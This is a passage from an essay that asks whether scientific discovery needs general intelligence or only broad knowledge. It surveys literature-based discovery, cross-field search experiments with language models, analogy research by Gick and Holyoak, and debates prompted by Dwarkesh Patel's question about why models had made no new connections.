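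Chalmers and colleagues argued that a separate module couldn't supply the descriptions, even in principle, because how someone perceives a situation can't be separated from the rest of their thinking. Gentner and others disagreed, and thought it useful to study mapping as a distinct process that works the same way whatever the subject.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, build on this criticism. The "easy problem" of science, as they define it, is to find the best answer once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way of scoring them, though they admit that this is often very hard. The "hard problem" is to come up with that specification. A scientist must decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it should obey, and often has to revise both decisions after seeing where they lead. They think great scientists are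 usually ordinary at optimization and stand out for the problems they specify.

One of their examples is STAHLp, a program from 1986 that rediscovered the role of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a heated metal gives off a substance called phlogiston and leaves behind a powder called a calx. STAHLp started with two beliefs:

- mercury = calx of mercury + phlogiston
- calx of mercury = mercury + oxygen

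Substituting the first line's expression for mercury into the second line gives "calx of mercury = calx of mercury + phlogiston + oxygen", which can't be right. The program searched for the repair that changed the fewest other beliefs, and added oxygen to the left side of the first line.

Antoine Lavoisier could not have started from there. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think air could combine chemically with other substances, and chemists did not routinely measure the air around a reaction. Lavoisier had to change what counted as an ingredient before anyone could write the second line. He also had to deal with many conflicting observations, from which STAHLp's developers selected two for the program to use.

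AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a much more useful system, but people framed its problem too. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and a chain of N amino acids has roughly 8ᴺ possible shapes, or about 10⁹⁰ for a chain of 100. Biologists had wanted to explain how the chain gets from one shape to another. AlphaFold2's designers set out to predict only the final shape, which let them use large databases of related sequences from other proteins. According to Battleday and Gershman, the typical error fell from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres. But the system doesn't explain how folding happens, and it does worse on proteins without well-studied relatives.

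The knowledge a discovery will need is even harder to predict than it first seems, because it depends on how the scientist frames the problem. Maxwell had no reason to think gears were relevant to magnetism until he had imagined his vortices, so even he could not have known beforehand that he would need to know about gears.

It also makes the case for general intelligence depend less on the famous stories. Battleday and Gershman point out that a first-year graduate student choosing a research problem faces the hard problem too. If framing a problem takes general intelligence, then ordinary science needs it, and it hardly matters how often discoveries depend on distant analogies.

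But they don't claim that it does. They hope to build systems that frame problems by studying how scientists do it, and they expect early versions to resemble new graduate students, who have some technical skill but need guidance. In 2024 they wrote that only humans could yet solve the hard problem, though they described the AI Scientist as arguably the first artificial scientist to address it. The AI Scientist is a set of language models that generates changes to machine-learning code, tests them and writes papers about the results. Its ideas were mostly modest variations on methods that had worked before. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their assessment of what machines can do is out of date, but the distinction between framing and solving problems is still useful.

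### From some discoveries to all of science

The first step of the argument concerns only some discoveries. If one discovery in a hundred needs knowledge from a distant field, a machine without that knowledge might still make the other ninety-nine. That machine could not fully automate science if this means making every discovery that people could make, but it might if this means doing most of the work that scientists now do.

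Rare cases can still matter a lot, because discoveries build on each other. Bensinger makes this point about new insights, which may lead to dozens of others that would have been impossible without them. Suppose that a line of research takes fifty new discoveries in a row, and that each has a 1% chance of needing a distant source. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For two hundred discoveries it is about 13%. A machine that lacked the knowledge would therefore get stuck on most long projects, unless it found another route or a person helped it past the obstacle. (As the case of Darwin suggests, there often is another route.)

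It also doesn't follow that a useful idea could come from anywhere just because nobody can tell in advance which idea will help. A plumber can't tell before arriving which tool a job will need, but a van with a hundred tools covers nearly every job. Similarly, a physicist might be unable to predict which idea will help and still find almost all the useful ones in physics, mathematics and engineering, as Maxwell did. The argument works only if no limited stock of knowledge would cover the cases. Kekulé's snake and de Mestral's burrs are the best examples of sources nobody would have thought to include, but the snake may have played no part in Kekulé's discovery, and the burrs led to an invention rather than a scientific discovery.

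### A broad community of narrow specialists

Even if science as a whole needs knowledge from every field, it doesn't follow that any one scientist does. The claim that each discovery can be made by someone is much weaker than the claim that one person can make them all. The first could be true of a community in which each person knows only one subject. The Alvarez team, which combined geology, physics and nuclear chemistry, shows how this can work on a small scale.

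Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. In biomedical research, for example, different systems might run experiments, model cells, compare proposals and manage projects, while people oversee the work. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all this as a single task for one generic system to learn.

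Drexler describes comprehensive AI services as a form of general intelligence, though they are often taken as an alternative to it. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of his slides, states that "automated service development is general intelligence". He objects to the assumption that the generality must belong to a single agent with its own goals. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Other critics expected a unified agent to outperform the combined services.

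For discoveries that cross fields, the more pressing difficulty is connecting the specialists. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He suggested that parts of the mind are modules, each handling one kind of subject, but that thinking and forming beliefs probably don't work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* explains that a fully "encapsulated" module can't look up information stored elsewhere while it works. An encapsulated module for geology, for example, couldn't check whether a fact about meteorites stored outside it was relevant. But choosing the best explanation depends on what is simplest and most relevant given everything a person believes. *The Mind Almost Works That Way* identifies this as perhaps Fodor's central reason for rejecting the idea that the mind is made entirely of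 modules.

Steven Pinker replied in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor was crediting one mind with what the whole scientific community had achieved over millennia. This is a fair objection to Fodor's picture of the individual, but a community still has to connect ideas from different fields, which it does by having members who talk to each other.

A set of specialised AI systems might find useful ideas from distant fields in either of two ways. A coordinator could decide which specialists to consult, but if nobody can predict where the useful idea will come from, the coordinator would need to know a little about everything. Or each system could send its problem to all the others. A thousand specialists form 499,500 possible pairs, which computers could manage, but a specialist in plumbing would have to understand a question about electric circuits well enough to see that pipes are relevant.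 Either approach requires some generality, though perhaps much less than a human scientist has.

Another weakness of the comparison with human science is that human specialists have a general ability to learn, even though their knowledge is narrow. A geologist may know nothing about nuclear chemistry, but she can follow an explanation of it and could learn it properly in a few years. Human science therefore shows that no single scientist needs to know everything, but it doesn't show that a community of narrow intelligences could do science, because there has never been one.

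Developers also now train one model on text from nearly every field and then give it many different research tasks, which is close to the approach that Drexler found hard to imagine. This favours Bensinger's forecast that general systems would come before a complete set of narrow ones, at least if a language model counts as general in his sense.

### From knowledge to intelligence, and from intelligence to agency

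The need for broad knowledge implies a need for general intelligence only if no simpler process could use that knowledge. Bensinger's point that scientists must choose what to think about supports the claim that none could, and so does the work on framing. The famous cases support it less, because they mostly show what the discoverers knew. For example, we can't tell from Shannon's case whether he needed all of his intelligence to match Boole's algebra to switches, or only a small part of it.

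The step from general knowledge to general agency needs separate evidence, and Drexler offers a good counterexample. A perfect translator would have to know about sport, chemistry, jokes and human motives, since texts mention all of them. But a translation program only turns one text into another. It doesn't need to make plans that last for months, and learning more chemistry wouldn't lead it to make any. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation.

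Science may depend more on choosing goals than many tasks do. Battleday and Gershman argue that a scientist needs taste, a sense of which problems matter and which explanations count, and that somebody must exercise it before a technical problem exists. Exercising taste comes close to choosing goals. But graduate students get much of their taste from their supervisors, and an AI system might get it from its users or from what it has read. An argument that discovery requires general agency would have to show either that nobody can supply the goals from outside or that the work fails unless the system pursues them by itself for long periods.

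People who think a language model's breadth is enough for discovery disagree with Bensinger about what it takes to use knowledge. They think a model can use what it knows when somebody asks the right question. Those who think breadth is not enough agree with Bensinger that science needs more than knowledge, but not all of them think the missing part has to be general. For some problems, it might just be a search through many candidates and a reliable way to check them.

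## The view that a language model's breadth of knowledge is enough

Someone can accept that discoveries need knowledge nobody could have picked out in advance, and still deny that a machine needs general intelligence or general agency to make them. On this view, only the knowledge has to be general, and language models already have it. A much simpler program can put it to use by working through possible combinations, or a scientist can do so by asking the model questions.

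The famous cases offer this view some support. Shannon was unusual in knowing both Boole's algebra and relay circuits. Any large language model now has knowledge of both, and some knowledge of a vast number of other pairs of subjects that few people have studied together.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

The idea is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that two published facts can together suggest a third that nobody notices, because nobody has read about both. Finding new hypotheses by linking published findings in this way became known as literature-based discovery.

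His best-known example, from another 1986 paper, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, concerns a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. In the A-B-C method that grew out of this work, C is a disease, A is a possible treatment, and B is something that connects them:

1. Choose C, in this case Raynaud's syndrome.
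2. Look for B in the articles about C. Some reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous, or thick.
3. Look for A in the articles about B. Some reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous.
4. Check whether anyone has already connected A with C. The articles on fish oil and the articles on Raynaud's hardly ever cited each other.
5. Propose that A might help with C, and test it on patients.

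Blood viscosity was one of several connections. Fish oil also makes platelets, the cells that start a clot, less likely to clump together, and it makes blood vessels less likely to narrow. Several connections are better evidence than one, because this kind of reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. For example, aspirin lowers a fever and malaria causes fever, but aspirin doesn't cure malaria.

In a trial published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients with Raynaud's fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks and exposed them to cold. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 46. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients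 whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The trial was small, and doctors still mainly prescribe drugs that widen the blood vessels. Swanson next proposed, in 1988, that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. Magnesium reduced the number of migraine attacks in one of two trials published in 1996 and showed no benefit in the other.

So a simple procedure, using only published articles, produced a new hypothesis that was at least partly right. Swanson reportedly noticed the first link by chance, but he and the neurologist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, that lists the terms two sets of articles share. A person still had to decide which terms were worth following up. A language model can do some of that, since it can infer from an article whether fish oil raises or lowers viscosity and whether a lower viscosity would help the patient.

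However, fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome both belong to medicine, and Swanson connected them through a chain of causes, not an analogy. His method works only if both sets of articles mention the same B, the linking concept. Maxwell had no such concept to connect gears with magnetism.

### Every pair of fields

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people greatly underuse connections between fields. In *The Promise of Polymath LLMs*, a 2026 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that most of his own contributions have come from applying what one field knows to the problems of another, and that he has become more productive with age because he keeps learning new fields. Someone who knows N fields can look for connections in

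N(N − 1) / 2

pairs of them. Each field can pair with N − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. For ten fields this is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. For 500 fields it is 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750. A person who spent one working day on each of those pairs would need about five hundred years.

Hanson gives some reasons why academics neglect these connections. Experts use one version of their field among themselves and show outsiders another. If somebody brings the experts' version into a second field, people there reject it when it differs from the version they know. Organisers of conferences on the overlap between two fields also usually invite the most prestigious people from each field rather than the less prestigious specialists in the overlap. As a result, Hanson says, nobody has resolved the contradictions between different fields' beliefs. He proposes asking language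 models to find contradictions between distant pairs of fields, replace them with more consistent views, and then repeat the process with the new views.

He is sure his proposal will meet many obstacles in practice, and says that models may not yet reason well enough, but he thinks it may be worth trying. The essay gives no example of a contradiction that a model has found. Finding a contradiction is also easier than resolving it. In the nineteenth century William Thomson calculated from the earth's loss of heat that the earth was probably less than 400 million years old, and later preferred a figure nearer 20 million, while many geologists and biologists thought it must be much older. Anyone who read both literatures could see the conflict, but settling it took the discovery of radioactivity, which gave geologists a way to date rocks.

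In *A golden age of science is coming*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) is more confident. Human scientists take decades to train and years more to reach the frontier of their field, a problem that economists call the burden of knowledge. Smith argues that AI removes this burden because a model can absorb the entire literature very quickly, and that human scientists can also use a model to find the frontier. He describes the scientific results so far as minor and preliminary compared with what he expects.

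Smith is also optimistic for a reason unrelated to breadth, which is that he expects AI agents to work as autonomous researchers, in numbers limited only by computer chips and data centres. That would require at least some agency, but his point about the frontier would hold even if people continued to run the research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI in roughly this way, as a tool that makes scientists more productive by improving their search through possible combinations, without fully automating their work. They expect it to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where surprising observations are rare.

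The disagreement may be partly about the word "intelligence". In an earlier Noahpinion essay, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith suggests that people a century ago would probably have counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. People stopped doing so once computers had both. If they also stop counting breadth of knowledge as intelligence, they may come to say that science never needed general intelligence.

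### A model trained on measurements

The astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, agrees that science needs breadth but doesn't think training on text provides it. She points out that a solar flare or a human body doesn't belong to any one discipline, while most scientific AI models do. AlphaFold, for example, covers only proteins. She wants to build a "polymathic" model that learns from many sciences at once. Its training data would come from telescopes, medical scanners, pressure sensors and simulations, because she thinks models trained on text and ordinary images can't reason from first principles about physical phenomena.

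Ho suggests a simple test of whether knowledge of one field helps in another. It compares how well two models do on field B, one trained on field A and then on B, and the other trained on B alone with the same amount of computing. Small and medium-sized tests on fluids have already given encouraging results. Models that first learned from simulations of biological fluids or oceans became better at aerodynamics and astrophysics.

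The same conservation laws apply to blood, seawater and the gas between stars, so it isn't surprising that training on one helps with another. The model uses the same internal numbers for every fluid, so nobody has to notice an analogy. These tests don't show that combining fields with less in common, such as fluids and genetics, would help. Ho acknowledges that researchers still have no rigorous way to measure how much knowledge passes between disciplines. Her proposal supports the claim that discovery needs broad knowledge, but if she is right about text, today's language models don't have enough of the right kind.

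### Removing the vocabulary

A language model might be useful even without any feeling for physics if it could recognise when two fields have the same problem under different names. Suppose a statistician wants to rank sports teams that haven't all played each other. Beating a strong team should count for more than beating a weak one, so each team's score has to depend on the scores of the teams it beat. Someone who ranks scientific journals has the same difficulty, because a citation from an important journal should count for more. One equation covers both:

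λxᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the score of team or journal i, λ is a constant that keeps the scores on a sensible scale, and Aᵢⱼ is the number of times that team i beat team j or that journal j cited journal i. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, is a variation on the same calculation. But a statistician who searches for articles about football will not find the ones about journals.

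*Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) describes a way around this. A language model rewrites each paper as a short account of what the paper computes, under instructions not to name the field or any well-known method. PageRank, for instance, becomes a random walk on a network. In Gentner's terms, the rewriting drops the attributes and keeps the relations. The model also labels each paper by features such as the kind of data it uses. An ordinary search program then looks for papers from different fields whose descriptions share words, the labels narrow the results, and a person checks what remains.

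To test the method, Kulikowski collected 109 papers on 18 kinds of mathematical problem. Pairing papers from different fields gave 5,812 pairs, of which 210 were true matches. The score is average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every other pair.

| What the search compared | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | about 0.04 |
| Abstracts, using the best of four programs trained on scientific papers | 0.18 |
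| Abstracts, matching words | 0.22 |
| Rewritten descriptions, matching words | 0.51 |
| Rewritten descriptions and labels, matching words | 0.56 |

Three of the four specialised programs were trained partly on which papers cite each other, so they tended to group papers by field, the opposite of what the task requires. Kulikowski also had a model alter ten of the papers. The new description had a similarity of 0.72 to the old one when the model changed the field but kept the calculation, and 0.46 when it kept the field but changed the calculation. The corresponding figures for the abstracts were 0.50 and 0.55. The descriptions therefore seem to reflect the calculation.

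The method does not need an especially capable model. Claude Haiku, a small, cheap model, did about as well on this test as the larger Claude Opus. On a bigger collection, Haiku did better than Opus because it used broad labels consistently, while Opus made finer distinctions that separated papers on the same problem. This is good evidence that broad knowledge and a simple search can achieve a lot.

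One match led to a working result. Doctors who prescribe the antibiotic vancomycin can use specialised software to estimate how quickly different patients clear a drug. The search placed a paper on this dosing problem near papers from machine learning, astronomy and nuclear physics. Kulikowski wrote about sixty lines of code using a standard method from those fields, and ran it on the dosing software's example data for a different antibiotic. The code estimated that patients clear the drug from 3.90 litres of blood per hour, compared with the specialised software's estimate of 4.00.

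But Kulikowski already knew about that match and had put the paper in the collection on purpose. A more realistic test used 501 papers, most of them unlabelled, which gave 82,786 pairs to rank. After Kulikowski set aside the planted pairs, three language models judged 8 of the top 30 to be genuine, against none of 30 random pairs. Some of the eight linked work that was not very far apart. The top pair, for example, linked two methods of working out the position or orientation of a moving object such as a spacecraft. Only two of the three models accepted a more surprising pair, between cooperation in evolutionary games and financial markets. The search also left 38% of the known matches outside its top 1,000 pairs. It could not have helped Darwin, because it skips any paper that doesn't contain a calculation.

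### Replaying findings from distant fields

Sleep inspired the method in *Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026). Dreams mix people and places that were never together, and some evidence suggests that sleep helps people discover hidden rules. Sapience, one of the paper's two systems, stores individual claims from scientific papers. It gives a language model claims from different fields, asks what mechanism they share, and saves the answer as a new claim. If it links two claims with confidences of 90% and 80%, it gives the link a confidence of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

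For example, some proteins hardly respond to a drug until enough of it has attached, and then respond sharply. Some materials similarly change state abruptly once enough of their parts have changed. Articles on the two subjects use different words, so a search for similar text would probably miss the connection, but a model given both claims may identify it. But when Zahn and colleagues combined findings from different branches of cosmology, they gained almost nothing over combining findings at random. They think this is because the branches already share most of their theory and methods.

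Zahn and colleagues also examined 37 known links between fields from the history of science, and compared them with pairs of papers from different fields in a collection of 50,000. The 35 links they could evaluate were at the 99.8th percentile for similarity, so the two sides of a successful link had much more in common than two papers from different fields usually do. This result is less useful than it sounds, because 50,000 papers form about 1.25 billion pairs, and the top 0.2% of those is still about 2.5 million. It also doesn't show whether replaying the claims would have led anyone to the known links, and they describe it as consistent with their explanation but not proof of it.

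In another test by Zahn and colleagues, a language model judged 46.7% of the real links to be genuine, but also 44.0% of the links between supposedly unrelated fields, so it seemed unable to tell the two apart. They concluded that the "unrelated" fields had too much background in common. When they repeated the test with fields that really were far apart, such as medieval history and the movement of galaxies, or music theory and marine biology, the model approved only 8.9% of the links.

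They treat the 35-percentage-point gap as a valuable warning that a weak comparison can make unrelated fields look linked. But the second comparison was much easier. Scientists rarely need help seeing that music theory won't explain marine biology. The useful skill is telling a real link from a plausible but empty one, and the first comparison gives no evidence that the model could do that.

Zahn and colleagues also withdrew an earlier headline result after finding that the judge approved almost every connection, including those within a single field. In a separate test with 15 problems, Claude Haiku produced no connections that a judge considered both genuine and new, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet produced four, and Opus produced eight. All three models have very broad knowledge, so breadth can't explain most of the difference. Finding a new connection takes more reasoning than redescribing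 a paper, which a cheap model may do well enough.

### Whether old links are a fair test

Most of this evidence comes from links that people already knew about, which are much easier to find. If somebody asks a model whether Malthus's ideas about population could explain how species adapt, the answer will be yes, with an explanation, but the person who asked had already connected the two ideas.

Hindsight can enter in less obvious ways too. A model may have read the paper that announced the link, so that it only has to remember the answer. Zahn and colleagues admit that this could explain some of their results. The choice of material can also reveal the answer. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins makes this complaint about BACON, much as Chalmers and colleagues did. Literature-based discovery has the same weakness, since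 researchers have often tested new programs on whether they can rediscover Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

This objection doesn't apply to Swanson, because he published his hypothesis three years before the trial. Researchers can get more evidence of that kind by training a program only on articles from before a certain date and then checking what scientists did afterwards. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in 2019 with a simple language program trained on the abstracts of materials science papers. They used it to pick out materials that might turn heat into electricity, leaving out any that scientists had already studied for that purpose. Its top fifty suggestions were on average eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to be studied for that purpose within the next five years. Memory can't explain this result, but the program was predicting what scientists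 would study, which is easier than predicting what would work, and all the papers came from related fields. Zahn and colleagues recommend a similar test for links between distant fields but haven't yet run one. Memory also can't explain results that nobody had found before, such as AI's work on the unit distance problem in geometry.

Even if models can find new links, they will find many false ones. Suppose that 100 of Hanson's 124,750 pairs of fields contain a useful link that nobody has noticed, and that a model judges them as well as it did in the easier comparison by Zahn and colleagues. It would approve about 47 of the real links, along with roughly 11,100 false ones, so fewer than one in 200 of the links it approved would be real. (The figure of 100 is invented, but the problem remains unless real links are very common.)

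Producing the candidates would cost very little. Zahn and colleagues spent about $7 to replay ten pairs of fields five times each, or 14 cents per replay, so a single pass through all 124,750 pairs would cost roughly $17,500. Someone who thinks breadth is enough can therefore discard most of the candidates. Kulikowski's labels can be used to filter candidates this way. When the search required two papers to agree on all four of the main labels, the share of true matches it kept fell from 87% to 15%, but the share of its results that were correct rose from 18% to 94%.

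Whatever passes a filter still has to be checked, and the work this takes varies widely. Kulikowski could test the match between drug dosing and astronomy with sixty lines of code, while testing Swanson's idea required 32 patients and twelve weeks of capsules.

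## The view that knowledge is not enough without something to put it to use

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models, which had memorised nearly everything people have written, hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and would work out a cure from that.

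Amodei said he wasn't sure. Models already showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but he thought their skill was still too low for big discoveries. He expected larger models to change that. He thought breadth would matter most in biology, where a scientist has to know many things, and less in physics, where a scientist has to think and come up with a formula.

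Patel's premise is now false. In 2026 language models settled several long-standing problems in mathematics, including the unit distance problem. But the models of 2023 already had very broad knowledge, and if discovery needed only breadth, they should have made these discoveries then. Something else must have improved since. The most famous results also came in mathematics, where researchers need fewer facts than in biology and a computer can often check the answer.

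### People also fail to notice

Patel assumed that a person would see the connections, which psychologists have reason to doubt. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

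Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are all mined so that a small group can pass safely and a whole army can't. The general divides the army, sends a group down each road, and has them all arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour.

| What the students had read | Did anyone tell them it might help? | Share who found the solution |
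|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| The general's story, which they could reread | Yes | 76% |
| The general's story and two irrelevant ones, from memory | No | 20% |
| The same three stories, from memory | Yes | 92% |
| The general's story alone, from memory | No | 41% |
| The general's story alone, from memory | Yes, after a first attempt | 76% in all |

The comparison between 20% and 92% involved only 27 students, but the difference is very large. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well. Of the fifteen students who got no hint, twelve said that it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the three who succeeded had used them. The hint said only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. So the students had the knowledge and could map it onto the problem, but most didn't retrieve it without the hint. Gentner,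 Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, describe the same pattern in other studies, where people usually apply an earlier case well once they have it in mind but often fail to think of it.

How people store an idea affects whether they find it again. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, replaced the story with two simple diagrams, one with a single large arrow and the other with several small arrows meeting at a point. According to Pedone et al. (2001), the diagrams made no difference until students got a hint, when the share who found the solution rose from about 10% to about 70%. When Pedone et al. animated the arrows to move towards the target, 55% of students found the solution with no hint.

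Comparing two examples also helps, because it draws attention to what they have in common and away from the soldiers and the roads. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, had students read about the general and about a fire chief who surrounds a blaze with people throwing buckets of water. Without a hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the tumour problem, against 16% of those who only read and summarised them. But in another experiment, where students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem, 11% of those who compared two stories solved it. After a week, 7% did. Spontaneous use of the stories survived a week only when the researchers added a third story, asked detailed questions about the stories and reworded the problem slightly.

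These students worked for a few minutes on a puzzle they had no stake in. A scientist who has been stuck on a problem for a year may be much more likely to notice a clue. Gick and Holyoak looked for this effect by giving some students the tumour problem before the story, but didn't find it. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem sometimes solved it after coming across a clue, without being told it was relevant. Whether or not being stuck helps, a person who had memorised everything would miss most of the connections Patel expected them to see.

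### Whether anyone only had to ask

If a one-line hint helps people so much, perhaps the models of 2023 also needed only a hint. That year, the economist Alex Tabarrok answered, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." In February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he found this less clear and said Patel had reported that nobody had given a good answer.

The same month, Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, made a much stronger claim in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025), writing that models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Since models know far more than any human, Wyeth concluded that they must lack some kind of cognitive function altogether. Wyeth said that a correct and reasonably novel paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics, with a model as its main contributor,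 would refute this. Mathematical work from 2026 meets that test, and Wyeth has since admitted to underestimating how far models that reason in writing could go.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, answered Wyeth with a second-hand story about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had read it somewhere, but the chemist couldn't find it anywhere, even knowing what to look for.

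Demski then asked other people for examples, under the title *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* One reply concerned an immunologist who wanted to stop immune cells from becoming exhausted as they attack a tumour. The immunologist told OpenAI's o1-pro to take inspiration from battle royale video games, in which the challenges keep escalating and players must adapt or lose. The model suggested, among other things, that current therapies may exhaust the cells by stimulating them too frequently. The suggestion greatly impressed the immunologist, but that does not make it a discovery. The model did the mapping, but the immunologist had already done the retrieval by choosing video games as the distant source.

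Some people who replied to Demski thought that single examples prove very little. One wrote that a model can occasionally be right by chance, so it should be judged on whether it produces and recognises insights about as often as scientists do. The same person had got useful ideas from models, but rarely, and only after doing 90% of the work of setting up the problem. Another warned that if you hint enough at the answer you believe in and the model offers ten solutions, one of them will sound right.

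So Tabarrok had a point, because models could do more than people had thought to ask of them. But his answer leaves the hardest part, knowing what to ask about, to the person asking. Gick and Holyoak could give their students a useful hint because they had written the general's story to match the tumour problem.

### Thinking without a prompt

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern found it puzzling that tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots without a single clear breakthrough. Gwern suggests that models lack two things. The first is learning from experience, since developers normally leave a model unchanged while people use it. Gwern knows of no one who produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories. The comparison is loose, because a model can write out a long chain of reasoning and refer back to all of it. The second is unprompted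 thinking. People have ideas in the shower about problems they put aside days ago, whereas a model does nothing until it gets a prompt.

Gwern proposes to supply the missing thinking with a program that runs in the background:

1. Pick two items at random from a large store of facts and ideas.
2. Have a model look for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction.
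3. Have a model acting as a critic score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Discard the poor results and add the good ones to the store.
5. Start again with another pair.

The third step assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one, much as laughing at a pun is easier than making one up. The fourth step lets the process build on its own results. Each addition to a store of N items creates N new pairs. The step also allows combinations of three ideas, because the program can later pair a useful link between two of them with the third. It would miss any trio in which no two ideas are interesting without the third.

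Nearly all the pairs would produce nothing useful. Gwern guesses that a system might spend up to twenty times as much computing on daydreams as on the work people want, and doubts that many users would pay this "daydreaming tax". AI companies might pay it, because they could train cheaper models on the few good results.

Goedecke, in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, tried something similar with five models from 2024 and 2025. The models produced only vague connections between two random ideas. For fungal networks and touch screens, for instance, a model might propose touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without sensibly explaining what that would look like. Random facts were also surprisingly hard to get, because a model asked repeatedly for a fact keeps returning to the same small set. Goedecke had to ask for twenty facts about one discipline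 after another, so a model can evidently know things that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

Results improved when Goedecke limited the ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a particular problem to work on. Choosing a familiar problem also helped, because Goedecke couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in an unfamiliar subject. The system eventually produced a few ideas that seemed new and promising. Running a model without a prompt was easy, but the loop became useful when a person gave it a goal and judged its output.

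### Too many combinations

Hanson's count of pairs of fields comes to a manageable number, but a discovery usually links two particular ideas, not two whole fields. Suppose that a store holds a million ideas. They form

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

pairs. At a tenth of a cent each, having a model examine them all would cost about $500 million. There are about 170 million billion sets of three, which would cost more than the whole world produces in a year.

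Gick and Holyoak saw the same difficulty in people. Their students could have tested each of the three stories in turn, but this would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost anything in a person's memory might be a useful source. Anyone who retrieves a distant analogy must have some way to avoid considering nearly everything else they remember.

A sense of what is promising would do that, but it is hard to specify. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that a correct new result is fairly easy to produce, for instance by chaining a few known facts. Finding one that matters is difficult, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. Gwern adds that the most valuable connections may look the least likely beforehand, so a filter could discard the connections it was meant to find.

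The objection is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Zahn and colleagues found that successful links from the history of science were typically at the 99.8th percentile for similarity. If most undiscovered links are like that too, a cheap program that compares texts could discard 99.8% of the 500 billion pairs, and a model could examine the remaining billion for about $1 million. But scientists found the historical links without such a program, so the sample may leave out the strangest links, which are harder for people to notice. Starting from a particular problem narrows the search much more than similarity does, because one problem paired with a million ideas makes only a million pairs.

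### What training rewards

Another explanation is that training teaches models to produce the text that people would probably write. Noah Carl reports in the magazine Aporia that the most popular answer to Patel on Twitter came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT. Michaud speculated that training a system only to predict the next word of human text may do little to make it learn the methods behind higher thinking.

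For example, suppose one article in a thousand about a disease mentions an unexpected link. A model that predicts such articles perfectly will mention the link with a probability of one in a thousand, so someone who asks it about the disease will nearly always get the usual account. If nobody has made the link, mentioning it never improves the model's predictions.

*A Bear Case* (2025) takes this view furthest. It claims that models can solve only problems whose solutions were in their training data, or problems very similar to those, and that they appear to generalise only because people underestimate how much the data contains. Models have since solved open problems, which is hard to reconcile with this claim unless the proofs were all close to something already published.

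A model can also learn much more than training directly rewards. Wyeth argued that models can't deliberate because they learn to predict only one word at a time. A commenter replied that the calculations a model does at one word feed into its predictions of much later words, so training also rewards it for preparing ahead. Wyeth agreed that this removed an important part of the argument. Another commenter pointed out that a model can still do only a fixed number of calculation steps before it must produce a word, so a longer line of thought has to pass through the words it writes.

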